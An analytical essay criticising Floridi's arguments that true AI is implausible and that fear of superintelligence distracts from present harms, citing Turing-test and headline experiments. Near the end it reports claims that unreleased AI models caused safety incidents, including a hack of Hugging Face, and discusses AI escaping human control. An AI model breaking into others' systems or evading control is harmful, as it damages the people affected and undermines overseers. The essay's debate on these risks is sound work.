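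*True AI is both logically possible and utterly implausible says Luciano Floridi* reproduces a passage from the Aeon essay in which Floridi also mentions "undecidable problems", for which no algorithm can always give a correct yes-or-no answer. The best-known is the halting problem, which Turing studied in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether any given program eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is yes and stops if it is no. When D runs on its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

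This is a real limit on computers, but it would make them less capable than people only if people could do better, and there is no sign that they can. A short program can search for an odd perfect number (an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) and stop if it finds one. For more than two thousand years, mathematicians could not say whether that search would ever end. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a machine settling any case that a person can settle. To use the theorem as an argument against AI, Floridi would have to show that human thought does something no algorithm can. The philosopher William Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that there is no accepted proof of this.

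Floridi also runs into difficulty when he appeals to Turing's remark that the question whether machines can think is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that Turing replaced the question with a more precise one about a game. Five Books quotes Floridi as saying that nobody can answer the original question because nobody knows what "think" is, or even what a "machine" is. Yet in the essay he answers that machines cannot think, which he cannot justify if the terms are as vague as he says.

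Floridi could avoid this objection by stipulating that intelligence includes understanding and consciousness. In the 2024 interview he went further and called "artificial intelligence" a contradiction in terms, like a happily married bachelor. In 2022 he had used the same example to illustrate logical impossibility, but said that true AI was possible. Taken literally, the later remark would make him an AItheist. He was more likely complaining about the name, but the remark shows how much of his case can depend on a definition.

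### A plate of aubergine

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the Turing test within five years. Floridi bet against this in 2015, promising to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner Prize gold medal before 16 July 2018. He invited Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt to take the bet and choose a food they disliked. No program won the medal.

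In 2022 Floridi recalled the bet with some satisfaction. He compared the Turing test to a driving test, where anyone who fails is an unsafe driver but someone who passes may be unsafe too. Passing was therefore necessary for a form of intelligence but not sufficient. He called the test a "very low bar" but wrote that "no AI has ever gotten over it".

That was true for less than three years. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Some of the language models were told only to pass as human. Others were also told to play a "persona", an introverted 19-year-old who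 used slang, wrote very short replies and knew little about the world. The study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

The table shows how often interrogators in the 1,023 games took the machine for the human.

| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
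| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human significantly more often than the actual humans did. It also met the standard Floridi gave in the Financial Times, that a machine passes if the judge cannot tell the difference 70% of the time. Turing's standard is easier and nearly the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. By that standard, GPT-4.5 and Llama passed overall even without the persona, though not among the undergraduates.

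Floridi has some grounds to criticize the interrogators in this study. As a Loebner judge, he had seen others waste their turns on questions such as "Do you like ice cream?" The interrogators here made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Saying something bizarre, or telling the witness to ignore its instructions, worked much better. Experts with an hour might well have identified GPT-4.5 as a machine. But Floridi cannot attribute its success to the old tricks he blamed for earlier failures, because ELIZA used those tricks in the same experiment and did far worse.

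Floridi considered passing the Turing test necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so he does not have to call GPT-4.5 intelligent because it passed. But he can no longer infer that no program is intelligent from the fact that they all fail, and now has to argue from what happens inside the machine. The study also casts doubt on whether passing is necessary. Interrogators were most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for *not* knowing something, so a machine can fail by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and does not measure intelligence directly.

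### Whether danger requires a mind

AI-risk writers mostly do not need to show that machines understand anything. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how far it exceeds human cognitive performance, and leaves open whether it would be conscious. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines someone inspecting a program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction. The risk depends on the system's capabilities and goals. Häggström makes the same point about motives in his reply to Searle, using the example of a chess program that comes to favour a move nobody taught it.

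Floridi answered in 2022 that machines do things better than people by processing more data more effectively, and that if someone defines thinking as exactly that, "then we are having a linguistic debate". This is a fair reply to anyone who tries to prove that machines think by redefining the word. But he also draws a conclusion about safety, and a dispute about a word cannot make anyone safer. Right after comparing the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero to a dishwasher, he writes that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded". The programs still win their games, and the comparison shows at most that they do not play as people do.

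Floridi concedes a good deal to the risk argument in his description of agency. He accepts that a machine with no mind can pursue a goal successfully, learn from the results and change its own rules, and that some of its tasks will be beyond human abilities. In the 2024 interview he even gave an example that a risk writer might have chosen. If the fire alarm goes off during a game of chess, a person leaves the building, but the AI system keeps playing until it burns. Floridi meant this to show how stupid the system is, but Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous for much the same reason, since it pursues its goal and ignores everything else people care about.

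The risk argument also requires a machine that is capable across a wide range of tasks, has a goal that conflicts with human interests, and is hard to stop. Floridi has not conceded any of these points. Enveloping suggests that machines will be helpless outside the settings people prepare for them, and he assumes that people will stay in charge. He said in 2024 that a motorbike goes faster than he does, but the real question is who drives it. These are claims about how machines behave, and they would need the same support even if machines had minds.

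Floridi has since restated the thesis without changing it much. In 2025 he presented AI as a new kind of agency, not a new kind of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, describes him as proposing that people stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are. That is a sensible question, and AI-risk writers could accept it, since they too care about what a system does and whether people can stop it.

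## Whether fear of superintelligence distracts from real harms

Floridi thinks the fear of superintelligence is harmful as well as mistaken, because it takes attention away from evils that people suffer now. In 2015 he called it "a rich-world preoccupation, likely to worry people in leisure societies" who forget about famine, poverty and environmental disasters. In 2022 he cited a 2019 report by UNICEF and the World Health Organization that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water, 4.2 billion had no safely managed sanitation and 3 billion lacked basic handwashing facilities. He thought it "immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios" in such a world, and wrote that, contrary to Musk's view, climate change is "our biggest existential threat".

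### The premises

Floridi never sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. People have limited attention and money for the world's problems.
2. Fear of superintelligence takes up some of both.
3. That fear is baseless, or the danger is far less urgent than present evils.
4. So the fear does harm, by leaving less for those evils.

The first premise is hard to dispute and the second is partly a matter of evidence, but the argument depends mainly on the third. Any precaution takes attention from something else, but it is a waste of time only if the danger can't occur. Floridi's examples show that he relies on this. He says that people who would rather be safe than sorry about the Singularity should also carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. However easy the stake is to carry, it is pointless because there are no vampires. He also scolds experts who say only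 that true AI is "not yet" possible. If that were the truth about the Terminator, he writes, "we should panic. Immediately." His advice to think about something else therefore depends on his certainty that true AI isn't coming, and his arguments for its implausibility don't justify that much confidence.

The figures on water are another weak point in the argument, because people who stop reading about superintelligence are unlikely to start working on sanitation. The same complaint would also count against most philosophy, including Floridi's work on the infosphere. The argument is more convincing when it concerns harms caused by AI, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, because the same researchers, reporters and legislators deal with both these harms and the warnings about superintelligence. Most of the critics who made the argument after ChatGPT appeared had harms of this kind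 in mind.

### Humanity at large

Floridi says people should worry about "humanity at large" instead of superintelligence. In 2022 he wrote that we "are and shall remain, for any foreseeable future, the problem". AI-risk writers could agree with much of this, since in Bostrom's paperclip story people build the machine and give it a badly chosen goal.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct similar reasoning as the "Argument from Human Frailty". On this argument, AI threatens human existence only in combination with human carelessness, ignorance or malice. People have good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that some catastrophes might not involve any obvious failing, for example if researchers who work separately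 and sensibly produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can call that a failing too, but then every harm from any technology comes from human frailty, and the claim gives no guidance. Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that people may have to study the catastrophes to find out which failings matter most. This last reply seems the best one, because an engineer who wants to prevent operator errors at a nuclear plant has to know how a meltdown happens.

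Floridi was slow to say what the real problems with AI are. His Financial Times column told readers to focus on the "actual challenges", but as Keen complained in The Next Web, "he doesn't tell us what those may be". Three months later, Floridi (2016) ended the Aeon essay with five recommendations, which he repeated almost unchanged in 2022:

1. Make AI environmentally friendly, and use the smartest technologies available against "concrete evils" such as environmental disasters, war and poverty.
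2. Make AI human-friendly, so that it treats people always as ends and never as mere means. (Floridi is paraphrasing Kant.)
3. Make AI's stupidity work for human intelligence. AI will destroy, change and create millions of jobs, and everyone should share the benefits while society bears the costs.
4. Make AI's predictive power work for freedom and autonomy. Marketing, nudging people and fighting crime should never undermine human dignity.
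5. Make AI make us more human.

These are aims that hardly anyone opposes. The third comes closest to a policy because Floridi says who should pay when people lose their jobs, though not how. In the fourth, he names some practices but doesn't specify which kinds of advertising or policing would offend against dignity. The fifth has little content, and he follows it with a general warning about misuse. In 2022 he extended the warning to "overuse" and "underuse", which is more interesting because it implies that too much caution about AI also does harm. He also called the five challenges "all equally important", which is odd because his argument is about where to direct limited attention.

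### Whether one worry crowds out another

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct the distraction argument, using articles and interviews from 2023 and 2024. In their version, talk of existential risk (by which they mean human extinction) increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. If it does all this, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

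They find these claims "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than the warnings are. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is weaker evidence than they suggest, because legislators had already spent time passing the bill. They concede that attention to existential risk could cause some distraction.

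One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI. A more serious limitation is that their version of the argument leaves out Floridi's third premise. They test whether the warnings have bad side effects, but Floridi could accept that the side effects are small and still say that any attention to an imaginary danger is wasted.

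The missing premise is central to Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). By "AI ethics" he means work on problems such as bias, privacy and deepfakes, and by "AI safety" work on keeping very capable AI under human control. If the two fields compete for a fixed amount of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. But warnings about catastrophe might increase the total. If safety gains ten units of attention and the total grows by fifteen, ethics gains five.

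Häggström says that only evidence can show which of these happens, and he cites two early attempts to gather it. Erich Grunewald found that measures of attention to AI ethics and funding for it rose substantially in 2023, after the open letters about extinction. But so much else happened in AI that year that nobody can say the letters caused the increase. An experiment by Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics.

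Häggström thinks it matters more whether the risk is real. He argues that if Meredith Whittaker, a critic of AI companies, is right to call it a "ghost story", there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere, but if she is wrong, attempts to silence the warnings are misguided. Floridi would presumably accept both claims, so they disagree mainly about the facts. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, also complains that critics rarely explain why the arguments for the risk fail. This is a little unfair to Floridi, who at least tries to explain it.

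Häggström also objects to calling loss of control a "long-term" problem, because by 2024 many leading experts thought the crucial breakthrough might come within the decade. Floridi can still argue that loss of control is unlikely and therefore less urgent than dirty water, but he can no longer safely assume that it is far off.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT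 rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses (the researchers had registered 69 in advance).

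| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, most of these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which casts some doubt on the title's confident claim, though the larger third study did not replicate the result. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

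This is decent evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about money and laws. The participants rated each kind of risk separately, so they could give both the highest score, while a research council that funds one project has to turn down another. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly counts the result against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

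### A defence from Turku

Floridi could find evidence about institutions in *Talking existential risk into being*, by Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024). They report that the British government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics in September 2023 without announcing it. The government had meanwhile set up a Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who has written about "God-like AI". Most of the organisations from which the taskforce hired its safety researchers, they say, promote concern about AGI. This is only one government, and the timing alone doesn't show that the taskforce took money or staff from the board. But Hoes and Gilardi could not have detected this kind of shift.

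The paper attacks what its authors call the "Existential Threat Argument", the claim that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, if not inevitable, and could lead to human extinction. They judge it by three standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which require a speaker to say what is true, mean it sincerely, and act within norms that the people concerned could accept. They conclude that it fails all three.

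They argue that people see and think but brains do not, so it is a mistake to explain intelligence by how a brain physically works and then expect to build it. This argument goes further than Floridi's, but it has the same weakness as his thesis about agency without intelligence, because a machine without a mind may still be dangerous.

The making of ChatGPT gives more substance to the phrase "rich-world preoccupation". OpenAI relied on low-paid workers in Kenya to classify data for it, while most of the benefits went to richer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on AI and the global South, also suggests that fear of extinction mostly serves wealthy parties in the North. But it finds that the usual focus on immediate harms does not properly describe the dangers to poorer countries. Floridi's critics could make the same objection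 to his five recommendations, none of which mentions the workers who classify data.

### Who profits from the warnings

In the interview published in 2024, Floridi added a charge of hypocrisy. He said the earlier Singularitarians were believers, but the people who now spread the story make money from it or run big research labs. His example was Musk, who signed the letter asking for a pause and soon afterwards was buying the technology to start an AI company. Floridi had made a similar complaint in 2015 about optimists such as Schmidt, saying that people with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you" are the last people you should ask whether something is possible. Westerstrand and colleagues add that OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law.

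A financial motive for warning about AI is a good reason to discount what someone says on authority, but not to reject arguments that anyone can examine, and Bostrom's book contains many of these. Floridi himself disclosed in 2022 that he had sat on two advisory councils for Google, which is no reason to ignore him either. It is also unclear whether warnings are profitable. They may advertise how powerful a product is, but as Swoboda and colleagues point out, they also make the public and policymakers more worried, which could bring more regulation.

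By November 2026, some of the warnings came from people with a financial reason to keep quiet, since their employers make money by releasing models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published by Axios, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

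The sources are anonymous, and a story about a secret model too powerful to release can make the company that built it look good. Still, Floridi's charge that those who profit from AI exaggerate its dangers fits the employees badly, because they are accusing those people of taking the dangers too lightly. Their complaint does support his view that humans are the problem, but a reckless executive is most worrying when the model is also hard to control.

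Mills also writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. She notes that these models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. But if they already break into other companies' computers, AI that escapes human control is partly a present harm, and concern about it is harder to dismiss as a distraction.

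### A case that doesn't depend on true AI

Floridi's practical advice might not depend on his forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also put present harms and human control first in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they argue from how slowly people adopt new technology. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Factories gained fairly little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous, even if the models improve quickly in the laboratory.

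The delay gives people time to notice what goes wrong and to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The two authors want governments to make society more resilient to AI's failures. They also think some measures against superintelligence would directly cause harm, since restricting who may build advanced AI would concentrate power in a few companies.

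They are sceptical about superintelligence, but their argument doesn't depend on true AI never arriving or on machines understanding nothing. A model could beat people at most intellectual tasks and still take decades to change how hospitals and banks work. This makes their case stronger than Floridi's and easier to test.

The case also depends on companies being willing to hold back. Swoboda and colleagues doubted in 2025 that they would, because no leading lab had joined the six-month pause. An Anthropic spokesperson has since told Axios that the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, so at least one lab will sometimes wait. The case is weakest inside the labs, which can start using a new model almost as soon as they have trained it. Some people in the debate that Mills describes want to reserve future frontier models for internal use.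 The spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a model can do serious damage from inside a lab, slow adoption everywhere else will not give people much time.
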